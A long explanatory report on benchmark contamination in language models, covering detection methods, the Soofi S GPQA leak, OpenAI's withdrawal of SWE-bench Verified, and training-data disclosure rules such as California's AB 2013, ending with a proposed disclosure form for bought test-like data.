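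Spiesberger and colleagues searched far more text, about 260 gigabytes. They computed embeddings for 1% of Olmo 3's pre-training data and all of its post-training data, which took two days on eight powerful graphics processors (GPUs). They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP exercise. This is less surprising than it sounds, because MBPP includes exercises as common as flattening a nested list, and their definition of a duplicate includes more general problems. They found no duplicates for MuSR.

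They then checked how many of the confirmed duplicates the standard methods would have removed. Searching for 13-word matches removed 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP duplicates. The best single method removed 6.5% and 0.3%, and all the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The test was somewhat unfair to these methods because the Olmo team had already cleaned some of the data with word matching, which probably removed the easiest cases. Even so, a developer's statement that it searched for 13-word matches is almost no evidence about whether its training data contains reworded questions.

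### The GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026 a German consortium of research institutes and companies released Soofi S, an open language model with about 30 billion parameters. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported that it scored 9.6 points higher on GPQA Diamond than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. GPQA Diamond is a 198-question subset of GPQA, a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GPQA*, experts from other fields answer only 34% of GPQA questions correctly, even after more than half an hour with full access to Google. The card includes a request not to post the questions online, to keep them out of training data.

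Shortly after the release, members of the AI community examined the published training data and found reworded questions from the GPQA test, including its Diamond subset, in a dataset called QA-base. The consortium had built QA-base from reworded questions for 25 benchmarks, in English and German, and it was supposed to contain only the questions that each benchmark sets aside for training. The model had been trained on the dataset ten times.

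*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), the consortium's revised technical report, confirmed the problem and explained its cause. GPQA has no training questions. The whole test is a single split (a division of the dataset) with Hugging Face's default label, "train". The consortium's software chose splits by label, so it treated the test as training data. A wider check found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks, but the consortium had not reported scores on those.

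Nothing in the training records had looked suspicious. QA-base supplied about 0.05% of the text in the second training phase. During that phase, the GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, or from 64 to 86 correct answers, and the HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points. Droste and colleagues write that such slow inflation looks the same as real improvement to a developer who follows only the scores.

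No one yet knows how much of the GPQA gain came from the reworded questions. To measure it directly, the consortium would have to repeat the second phase without them. The whole project used 253,000 GPU-hours, and that phase processed about a quarter of the training text, so repeating it would take roughly 60,000 more. Instead, the consortium withdrew its GPQA results, recalculated the averages for all the models it compared, and released a corrected version of QA-base. It said the models' ranking did not change.

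Nicolas Flores-Herr of the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, one of the project's leaders, told The Decoder that the incident showed the value of openness, since outsiders could find the mistake only because the data was public. The consortium also said that a separate evaluation with unpublished test questions had confirmed its results. Ellamind, the company that ran that evaluation, belongs to the consortium, so it was not an independent check.

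The consortium now requires someone to confirm from each benchmark's original publication which part is for training, which would have prevented this mistake. It now also searches for word sequences shared by the training data and the tests, but this could easily miss reworded questions. A search by meaning would have taken very little compute. At the speed Spiesberger and colleagues achieved, computing embeddings for all of QA-base would take well under an hour.

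Outsiders could not have searched all of Soofi S's training data, because the consortium licensed Genios, a commercial archive of 193 million articles from German newspapers and trade magazines, and published only summary statistics about it. Reworded GPQA questions are unlikely to appear in a newspaper archive. But if a vendor had sold the consortium QA-base on similar terms, outsiders would have seen only the dataset's name, its size and a plausible rise in the score. Only the vendor, the consortium and anyone they allowed could have searched the questions, and the consortium had already trained on them ten times without noticing.

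## Testing for exposure when the training data is hidden

An evaluator of a commercial model can rarely search its training data the way outsiders searched Soofi S's, and has to look for signs of the test in the model's answers or token probabilities. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes three levels of access. With white-box access, the evaluator has the model's weights. With gray-box access, the evaluator can see the probability the model assigns to each token, but not the weights. With black-box access, which is all that most commercial developers offer, the evaluator sees only the model's text.

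### Asking the model to repeat the test

A completion test requires only black-box access. The evaluator gives the model the start of a test question and asks for the rest, word for word. If the model continues for several lines and gets unusual names and numbers right, it has almost certainly trained on the question or on a page that quotes it. A failure is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, since a model can learn the answer to a question without being able to recite the question.

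*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) describes TS-Guessing, a version for multiple-choice tests that is harder to pass by guessing. The evaluator hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to supply it. Suppose the sodium chloride question offers 0.2, 0.1, 2.0 and 0.34 moles per litre, and the evaluator hides 0.34. A good chemist can calculate the correct answer, 0.2, but cannot work out that the question writer also included 0.34. A model that supplies the hidden option on many questions has probably seen the test, and Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, report that some commercial models could do this. But some wrong options are predictable, such as the correct answer with its decimal point moved, so the evaluator should also try the method on new questions to learn how often a model guesses correctly.

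Some test makers put a canary string, a long random code that a model could not guess, in every file. Developers can search their data for the code and remove the files that contain it, and evaluators can ask a model to recite it. The blog tianpan.co (2026), a second-hand source, reports that an unreleased base version of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both reproduced the canary string of BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks. A model that recites the code has trained on some text that contains it, perhaps only a web page about the benchmark. If the model cannot recite it, the developer may have removed the marked files but kept copies without the code.

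### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

If a published test lists its questions in an arbitrary order, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than others. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) builds a statistical test on this idea. The evaluator joins the questions into one long text, records the probability the model assigns to it, and does the same with the questions in other orders. Five questions can be arranged in 120 orders, so a model that had never seen the file would have a 1 in 120 chance of assigning the highest probability to the published one.

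A whole test has far too many possible orders to try them all, so Oren and colleagues cut the file into 50 pieces and shuffled the questions within each piece about 50 times. For each piece, they subtracted the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the original. If the model has not seen the file, these differences should average about zero.

Oren and colleagues tested the method's sensitivity by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on ordinary text plus ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. The method detected all seven test sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data, but none of the three that appeared once. For the seven it detected, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was at most 2 in 100 billion. In a further experiment, the method needed about four copies of a test set to detect it reliably. Oren and colleagues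 then checked four open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and found little sign that the models had memorized whole tests. The clearest exception was Mistral on an easy science test, but with so many comparisons, that result could be due to chance.

A positive result is strong evidence, because the evaluator chooses the rate of false alarms in advance. That rate no longer holds if the order of the questions is not arbitrary, for example if they are numbered, so Oren and colleagues ask test makers to shuffle their questions before publication. A negative result makes it unlikely that the model saw the file many times in its published order, but does not rule out other kinds of exposure. Despite the paper's title, the method needs gray-box access, since the evaluator must get probabilities for text that the model did not write.

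### Guessing from probabilities whether a text was in training

Membership inference uses the same probabilities to judge whether a particular text was in the training data. One method, Min-K% Prob, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in the text, say the lowest 20%. New text usually contains a few tokens to which the model assigns a low probability, such as "5.85" in the sodium chloride question. Training on the text should raise those probabilities, so a high average suggests that the model was trained on it.

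Tests of whether a model saw a particular question in training often give useless results. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* reviewed 50 papers, tested three common assumptions behind detection methods, and found that the methods could do about as well as random guessing on pre-training data. A 2025 thesis, *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs*, found that no technique it tried reliably separated mathematics problems that models had seen from ones they had not. Combining the techniques didn't help much.

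Dataset inference combines weak signals of exposure from many questions. The evaluator needs a second set of questions that resembles the suspect set but was certainly not in the model's training data. If the combined signal is stronger for the suspect set, the evaluator concludes that the model was trained on it.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods of this general kind on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 outcomes were correct. One method, LLM Dataset Inference, got 28 of 32 cases right when comparing random parts of the same public text collection. It did much worse with the open model OLMo 2 and three benchmarks. OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of GSM8K but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test, yet the method flagged all three benchmarks for every size of the model, so six of its nine alarms were false.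 It got 12 of 18 cases right, while always answering "not trained" would have got 15 right.

The false alarms probably arose because the two parts of a benchmark can differ in difficulty or style, so a model may predict one part better even if it was trained on neither. An evaluator who compares an old test with newly written questions runs the same risk.

CoDeC, another of the three methods, needs no comparison set. It measures how often a model becomes less confident about the text of one question after being shown another from the same test. An example should help a model that is new to the material, so frequent drops in confidence suggest earlier exposure to the test. But CoDeC gave high scores both to the parts of the text collection that models had trained on and to the parts they had not. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend it only for comparing many models on one dataset and picking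 out unusual ones.

### How much exposure a test would miss

A test that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found something. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the smallest share of exposed questions that a test can detect with 80% probability, when it accepts a 5% rate of false alarms:

smallest detectable share = 2.486 / (e × √m)

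Here m is the number of questions, and e is the strength of the signal, which is the difference between the average results for seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. The researchers trained a small model on questions from SQuAD, a reading test, showing it each question four times. The signal was about 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for reworded versions and 0.44 for versions with shuffled words. There was no signal when the model had seen only the answers.

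With these values, a 100-question chemistry test would reveal exposure if the training data contained exact copies of about 25 questions or reworded versions of about 36. If only 10% of the questions had reworded versions in the training data, the test would need about 1,260 questions. These figures are probably optimistic, because in direct trials the formula recommended too few questions. The signal may also be quite different in a large commercial model. To measure e, the evaluator needs questions that the model has definitely seen and others that it definitely has not, which an outsider testing a closed model seldom has.

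*Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines several detectors in a way that limits the share of false alarms among the questions they flag. This makes a positive result easier to trust, but the evaluator still doesn't know how much exposure the detectors missed.

### Comparing old questions with fresh ones

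An evaluator can also ignore the traces and measure the effect on the score. This requires new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty, but black-box access is enough. If the model does clearly worse on the new questions, its old score was too high.

The best-known early study of this kind is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), by Zhang, Da and colleagues, all at the data vendor Scale AI. It used GSM1k, a new set of problems modeled on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K and written by people without help from AI. The researchers began with 2,108 problems and kept 1,205 after checking the answers and matching the size of the numbers to GSM8K.

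Much of the work went into showing that the new problems were as hard as those in GSM8K. People asked to pick out one new problem mixed with four from GSM8K were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models that predate GSM8K's publication also did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families showed a gap at almost every size, but the leading models of the time showed little or none. Zhang and colleagues think the leading models had probably learned enough arithmetic to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. They point out that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and that the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even models with large gaps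 could solve many new problems. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

The gap was larger on average for models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K questions, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps, although it assigned the questions fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chosen between versions of a model by their benchmark scores. Buying test-like material would fit the first explanation.

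Evaluators can learn little about current models from GSM1k. GSM8K had become too easy by mid-2024, when the best models were scoring above 95%. Evaluators can also no longer assume that GSM1k's questions are new to a model, because Zhang and colleagues promised to publish them by June 2025.

*ConStat* (2024) extends the approach to other tests. It compares a model's score on the original benchmark with its score on reworded questions, artificial ones or another benchmark for the same task, then compares that difference with the differences for a group of reference models. If the new questions are harder, every model should lose points, so only an unusually large loss counts as contamination. The method found high levels of contamination in several popular models, including some from the Mistral, Llama and Yi families. However, if the developers of the reference models bought the same practice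 questions, a large loss will look normal.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Exposure can be hard to separate from other faults in newer programming benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from public Python projects. In each task, the model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its changes. OpenAI released this version in 2024 and withdrew its support in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives exposure and faulty tasks as the reasons.

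GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which was the first evidence of exposure. In one task, the hidden tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from later versions of the software.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to elicit signs of earlier exposure to it. GPT-5 had the correct repair, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the repair or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks.

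The published examples vary in strength as evidence of exposure. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and produced the corrected code with its line numbers, which would be very hard to guess. GPT-5.2 received a hint that the software should not query the database when the username is missing, from which a competent programmer could infer most of the repair. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines that the repair had deleted, but these were in the old code, which a model receives during the test.

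This shows that the models had seen material about some tasks. That material could have come from the projects' own public pages, since each identifier contains the number of the original code change. OpenAI did not say how many tasks the models could reproduce or how many points this added to their scores.

The evidence of faulty tasks came from a separate audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had requested. The percentage applies only to the audited tasks, and the 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the whole benchmark. If all 82 are impossible without inside knowledge, an unexposed model could score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so further gains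 could easily have come from exposure.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The same questioning had found fewer and milder signs of exposure on that benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete repair. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-Bench Pro when it came out, compared with more than 70% on the old benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith caution that the new tasks are deliberately longer and harder, so the difference in scores does not measure contamination the way a difference from a matched copy like GSM1k might.

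Scores on the 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracts the recommendation and reports a later audit, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The audit looked for faulty tasks and did not test for exposure. Some of the faults let incomplete fixes pass, so it is unclear whether the faults raised or lowered scores overall.

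### Exposure during reinforcement learning

Developers often use bought tasks in reinforcement learning, where tests based on the probability a model assigns to a question are especially weak. The reward depends on the model's answer, so training need not make the question's wording more probable. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) says that such training can erase the usual signals. This may also be why Math-Shepherd, which went through reinforcement learning, had a large gap between its GSM8k and GSM1k scores without assigning high probability to the GSM8k questions.

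The survey describes a method called Self-Critique that looks at the model's answer instead. The model answers a question, then criticizes its answer and tries a different approach. At each token, the evaluator records the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If the two answers have very similar entropy patterns, the model may be stuck on one memorized solution.

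Self-Critique needs gray-box access, and it can give a positive result even when the model hasn't seen the problem in training. Some problems have one obvious solution, and a model that is good at them may give it both times. To check for this, the evaluator would need to run the method on fresh problems of the same kind and see whether the results for the old ones differ.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also escape detection. Zarzecki and colleagues tested seven medical models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. All seven had trained on the MedQA training split, but LLM Dataset Inference did not detect this in any of them.

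### Applying the tests to a bought set

In the first example, model B's developer had bought reworded versions of 50 of the benchmark's 100 questions. The vendor would have no reason to copy the canary string, and the bought file would not keep the benchmark's order. The model might be unable to complete the original questions because it was trained on different wording. It might complete the vendor's versions, but the evaluator has no copy of them. Membership inference can also be run only on the original questions, and the rewording may leave too little signal to detect.

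A mistake in a benchmark's answer key might reveal exposure even if a vendor has reworded the questions. If the vendor keeps the wrong answer, a model trained on the reworded question may give the same wrong answer to the original. One such match could be an ordinary error, but several would be suspicious, especially if other models make different mistakes. A careful vendor would correct the answers, though, which would remove this evidence.

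Fresh questions are the most promising test, but they reveal less when practice also improves scores on unseen questions. When practice also helped with the uncopied half, model B scored 85% on the benchmark, 70% on that half and 60% on questions by other authors. New questions in the same style would therefore reveal 15 points of the 25-point difference. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment with MuSR, practice raised scores on unseen questions as much as on seen ones, so new questions in the same style would have shown no gap.

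If the developer buys new questions of the same type instead of reworded ones, none of the old questions has an advantage. Angulo and colleagues therefore say that this kind of contamination "leave[s] no inflation signal". Only questions with a different structure, format or author can reveal its effect. The evaluator should also give those questions to models that haven't had the same practice, to check whether the questions are just harder.

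A developer that wants to hide exposure is even more likely to escape detection. A 2024 paper by Dekoninck and colleagues, cited by Shihab and colleagues, describes evading detection as "(too) easy" in its title. Oren and colleagues designed their order test for accidental leaks and say that deliberate concealment could be nearly impossible to find. A clean result is therefore weak evidence of no exposure when the developer knows which tests an evaluator will run.

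Nourbakhsh and colleagues systematically reviewed 55 studies in 2026. According to Landgrebe and Smith, the review sorted contamination into kinds, with verbatim copies at one end and leaks about the task as a whole at the other. It found no detection method that evaluators can depend on for every kind of contamination, every level of access and every training stage. Landgrebe and Smith cite the review in an argument that artificial general intelligence is impossible, so they have a reason to stress the weakness of benchmarks, but experiments by Zarzecki and colleagues support the same conclusion. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, also finds that no single method covers every type of contamination, though it considers score comparisons, such as ConStat, more robust to rewording than searches for exact text.

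The table shows what each test can detect when the evaluator has the benchmark but not the bought set.

| Test | Access needed | Exact copies | Reworded versions | New questions of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing questions or hidden options | Text only | Yes, if the model memorized them well | Rarely | No |
| Reciting a canary string | Text only | Only if the copies kept the string | No | No |
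| Comparing published and shuffled orders | Probabilities | Yes, if the whole file appeared several times in order | No | No |
| Membership or dataset inference | Probabilities and matched unseen questions | Sometimes, with many questions | Sometimes, but the signal is weaker | No |
| Self-Critique | Probabilities | Possibly, if the model memorized a solution | Possibly, for the same reason | Unlikely, since skill can look similar |
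| Comparing old and fresh questions | Text only | Yes, if the old questions gained more | Yes, if the old questions gained more | Only if the fresh questions are of a different type |

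## Asking developers to disclose what they bought

Tests for exposure work worst when a developer has bought new questions of the same type, so the evaluator depends on the developer to disclose the purchase. Several laws and proposals would make developers say more about their training data, and a hypothetical case shows how much each would help. Suppose a developer pays a vendor for 5,000 chemistry questions written to resemble a named benchmark without copying any of its questions. The developer uses them in reinforcement learning, releases the model three months later and advertises a high score on the benchmark. An outside evaluator then runs the benchmark. To interpret the result, the evaluator needs to know before publishing that the developer bought the questions and that they were written to resemble this benchmark.

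### Reporting overlap with the test

Zhang and colleagues want every developer that reports a score on a public test either to release its training data or to publish how much of the test appears in that data. They compare this to statistics, where people expect a confidence interval next to an estimate. They would let developers choose how to measure the overlap, provided they describe the method and give a figure for each test. A developer that removed all matches before training could report zero.

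Only nine of the 30 developers in Zhang and colleagues' survey met this standard. It was a low one, since they did not judge whether a developer's method was any good. They wrote to each developer that fell short, and this produced new information about three models.

The developer in the test case could meet the standard without revealing the purchase. A search for shared runs of 13 words would probably find no match between the benchmark and 5,000 newly written questions, so the developer could truthfully report an overlap of 0%. Zhang and colleagues say overlap could also extend to whole tasks or subjects but do not recommend a particular method. Releasing the training data would expose the purchase, but the vendor's contract would probably forbid it.

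Zhang and colleagues first tried to get developers to agree on a standard protocol, with shared benchmarks and software. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but most developers did not, which the researchers attributed to a lack of incentives. Honest developers still have something to gain. For example, critics accused OpenAI of cheating with o3 on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, and OpenAI denied it. Without information about the training data, outsiders cannot confirm the accusation or clear the company.

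Disclosure has shown little sign of improvement since. The later review of 41 model releases gave none of them credit for reporting overlap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which can score developers only on what they choose to publish, found that the average had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, and that training data was among the topics companies were least open about. According to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), this edition made several indicators stricter and added four companies, including DeepSeek and xAI. These changes account for some of the fall.

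### Publishing results question by question

Evaluators could also publish more of their own data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that anyone who reports a benchmark score also release the questions, the test conditions, the model's answers and the score for each answer. The paper introduces OpenEval, a collection of 10.7 million answers from 444 models.

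These records can reveal faults that a total score hides. For each question, the researchers calculate how closely models' scores on that question correlate with their scores on the rest of the test. A good question has a high correlation because strong models tend to answer it correctly and weak ones do not. One question in MMLU had a correlation of 0.84. Others had correlations near zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them. In a test of simple deduction about which animals fear which, the questions fell into groups that closely matched their correct answers, such as "wolf" or "sheep". Models' scores therefore depended partly on which animal they tended to name.

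An evaluator could look for signs of practice in a similar way. Suppose models that score about the same overall as the suspect model usually answer eight of the benchmark's 20 electrochemistry questions correctly. If the suspect model gets 17 right, chance is an unlikely explanation. The model may have practised on similar questions, or it may just be good at electrochemistry. But if the 5,000 bought questions cover every topic in the benchmark evenly, no topic will stand out.

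Item-level records become more useful if the purchase comes to light later, because anyone can remove the questions closest to the bought ones and recalculate the score. But publishing the questions and showing which ones models fail also gives vendors a very good guide to what to write next. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues in response that developers can use the published questions to filter their training data, and that evaluators can withhold some questions or delay their release. Filtering removes copies, but it would leave the 5,000 new questions in the training data.

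### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of a model's training content by the time the model goes on the European market. The European Commission's template for the summary covers post-training as well as pre-training, so it applies to the chemistry questions. But for data licensed commercially from rights holders, a developer only has to say whether it has licensed any and tick the type of content, such as text or images. A developer that licenses a newspaper archive already answers "yes" and "text", and buying the 5,000 questions would change neither answer. Private datasets from other third parties have a separate entry, but a confidential purchase would go unnamed there too.

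The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can get more information. Article 53 of the Act requires developers to keep technical documentation and provide it to the Office on request. The documentation must cover the type and origin of the training data, how the developer obtained and selected it, and the number of data points. An official who asked specifically about data bought for reinforcement learning might well find the purchase. But the documentation does not have to link a dataset to a benchmark, and the Office must protect trade secrets. An outside evaluator would probably see the documentation only when testing the model on the Office's behalf, which the Act allows.

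Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, points out that Article 53 also requires developers to give technical documentation to businesses that build on their models. It also cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing what data went into several of their largest systems.

### California's question about purchases

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, is the only one of these rules that directly requires a developer to tell the public whether it bought its data. The current text is in *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, an entry in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a summary of the datasets used to develop it, covering 12 topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, their purpose,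 the number of data points, when the developer first used them, and "whether the datasets were purchased or licensed by the developer".

A developer that described each dataset separately would reveal a lot about the chemistry questions. The entry might name the vendor, give the size as 1,000 to 10,000 questions, state the purpose as improving scientific reasoning, and date the first use to March. The timing would also help, since the law requires the summary before each release or substantial modification. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), a modification can include retraining or fine-tuning. But an evaluator who tests a model before its release might still have to wait for the summary.

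The law calls for a "high-level summary", and developers have responded by describing all their data together. The law firm Davis+Gilbert reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published statements by the deadline. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from third-party partnerships, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives the size as trillions of tokens. The 5,000 questions would belong under partnerships or human trainers, so OpenAI could buy them without changing this statement. If each question and its solution ran to 1,000 tokens, the set would have 5 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, three million times as many.

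Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues, mainly from an AI detector's result, that Claude wrote Anthropic's statement. More usefully, he compares the statement with the law. Anthropic writes that its datasets contain "billions of tokens", which Johnston thinks is too low by a factor of at least 10,000. Anthropic also says the data may include aggregate consumer information, to the extent that its sources contain it. The statement refers readers to each model's system card for the period of data collection, but Johnston could not find the period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. He also found no clear mention of the printed books that Anthropic had spent many millions of dollars on. If a general description can leave out a purchase that large, it can also leave out an order for 5,000 questions.

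Johnston still thinks Anthropic's statement may be the best of those he compared. He also faults the law for requiring developers to disclose when they first used a dataset but not whether it contains information related to benchmarks. A developer could answer every question in good faith and still leave out the most important fact in the test case.

Developers have little reason to volunteer more. The financial news site PYMNTS expects other developers to copy the first statements, because the law allows estimates and general descriptions and the state has given no guidance on enforcement. The law sets no penalty of its own. According to Popular AI, California would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so.

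Another California bill, AB 412, would go further for copyright owners. LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation, describes a 2025 draft that would let owners sue a developer that failed to give them a list of their works used in training. AGORA's *California AB 412 (Use of copyrighted material in Generative AI)* shows that the bill had not become law by April 2026. A benchmark's owner could use this right to look for copied questions. But it would not help outsiders learn about the 5,000 new questions, because those belong to the vendor or the developer, who both already know about them.

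### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California on 29 December 2025 to stop it from enforcing AB 2013. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked the court to block the law while the case continued, on three grounds:

- The sources and sizes of its datasets, and the ways it cleans them, are trade secrets. US law treats trade secrets as property, so the state would be taking property without paying for it.
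- The law forces the company to speak, in breach of the First Amendment.
- The law is too vague, because it does not define "dataset" or say how general a high-level summary may be.

The third ground applies directly to the test case because a developer could treat either the chemistry order or everything it bought that year as one dataset, and the law does not specify which is right.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to temporarily block the law on 4 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which states can regulate more easily than other speech. xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's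 lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November. The appeal concerns only the temporary block, and developers must still publish their summaries while it is pending.

Several groups have supported the law in court, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by one of them, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). CAIDP's joint brief with other researchers, quoted in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), includes benchmark contamination among the things that undisclosed training data can hide. This is true, but the law does not require developers to look for contamination or report it.

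The ruling could matter more for future disclosure rules than for the one xAI is challenging. US courts apply a fairly lenient test, the Zauderer doctrine, when a government requires a business to state plain facts about its product. LawAI, a legal research institute, says xAI wants to limit this test to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. According to LawAI, this would put other AI transparency laws in doubt, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports the same worry among legal experts. A rule requiring developers to disclose purchases of test-like data might survive even under xAI's narrower version if it applied only to developers that advertise a benchmark score, because the disclosure would then correct a possibly misleading advertisement. The rule would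 be harder to justify for a developer that published no score and was tested by someone else.

### Trade secrets, contracts and cost

xAI argues that rivals would use any account of its data to fill gaps in their own. Its motion gives the example of a developer that trains a legal model on a less obvious collection of court documents, or on briefs it has assembled itself. A competitor that learned of the source could get the same material. This is a reasonable concern about an unusual archive or a new kind of training environment. It is much weaker for practice questions that follow a public benchmark, since vendors already advertise these to every developer. A rival would learn that the developer was working on chemistry, which the advertised score has already told it.

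xAI also claims in the motion that consumers care how well a model performs, not what data it learned from. As evidence of the value of its datasets, it says that its models have "consistently topped performance benchmarks". But if some of those datasets had consisted of practice for the benchmarks, the scores would be poor evidence of how well the models perform for consumers. Nothing in the motion suggests that they did, but a reader cannot check.

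Vendors' contracts are a more practical obstacle, because a developer may have promised not to name the vendor or describe the product. A law can override such a promise, but a voluntary scheme cannot. A public form can avoid most of this problem by replacing the vendor's name with a code, which the developer could explain to an evaluator in confidence. New contracts could permit this, much as Epoch AI now promises to name the funders of its benchmarks.

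Vague answers are harder to prevent. A developer can say "we use data from third parties", which discloses almost nothing and which nobody can prove false. Closed questions help, such as "Did any order name a benchmark?", which can be answered only with yes, no or unknown. If a developer falsely answers "no", it has made a specific claim that a regulator or a court could check against the contract.

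xAI also complains about the work, saying that full compliance would mean locating and summarizing the datasets behind every model it has released since 2022. A narrower rule could start with new purchases and leave out web pages and general archives. By Cai's estimate, a leading developer works with 20 to 30 vendors, so its purchasing staff could probably draw up a list from invoices. Searching a few thousand questions for matches costs very little. Finding out which of the bought files went into which model could take much longer if the developer has kept poor records, but a developer that cannot find out should say so.

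### A form with eight fields

The form below would cover the test case without publishing any questions. A developer would fill out one for each group of similar purchases and give it to evaluators before they begin testing, or publish it with its own score. A developer that had made no such purchases would sign a statement saying so.

| Field | What the developer reports | Entry in the test case |
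|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and period | The model versions covered, and the date of the last purchase counted | Version 4.1, purchases up to 30 June |
| 2. Content | Subject, level and format | Graduate chemistry, short questions with one answer |
| 3. Amount | Items delivered, and items used after any rewording or copying, in ranges | 1,000–10,000 delivered, the same number used |
| 4. Source | Type of supplier, its name or code, and whether other developers can buy the same material | Vendor 07, exclusive |
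| 5. Connection with a test | Any test named in the order, the specification, the vendor's offer or related messages, or used to decide whether to buy or keep the material | The name of the benchmark |
| 6. Use | Training stage and dates | Reinforcement learning, March to May |
| 7. Search for matches | Tests searched for, method and result | Word sequences and meaning: no equivalent questions, 300 on a shared template |
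| 8. Gaps and signature | What the developer could not establish, and who is responsible for the answers | Subcontractors unknown, signed by the head of data |

The fifth field matters most because people can dispute whether two questions are similar, but whether an order named a benchmark is a matter of record. The field also covers tests the developer used to choose the material, since a careful buyer could ask for "hard chemistry questions with single answers" without mentioning a benchmark. If the developer then kept the set because it raised a benchmark score, it would have to report the connection.

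After reading the completed form, the evaluator would know to add chemistry problems in another format, written by people with no link to the vendor. The third field has space for two numbers because a developer's staff may turn each bought question into several. The fourth shows whether other models in a comparison could have been trained on the same material.

A threshold is necessary, since almost everything a developer buys will resemble some test. The form could apply only when a purchase has a connection under the fifth field, or when a search by meaning finds more than, say, 1% of a test's questions or their templates in the bought material. The exact figure would be somewhat arbitrary, and some developers would try to stay just below it, but a much lower one would produce hundreds of forms that nobody would read.

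A dishonest developer could still leave the fifth field blank, and the evaluator could not detect the omission from the form alone. The table compares the form with the other instruments, assuming developers answer truthfully but volunteer nothing extra.

| Instrument | Would it reveal the 5,000 questions? | To whom? | In time to interpret the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
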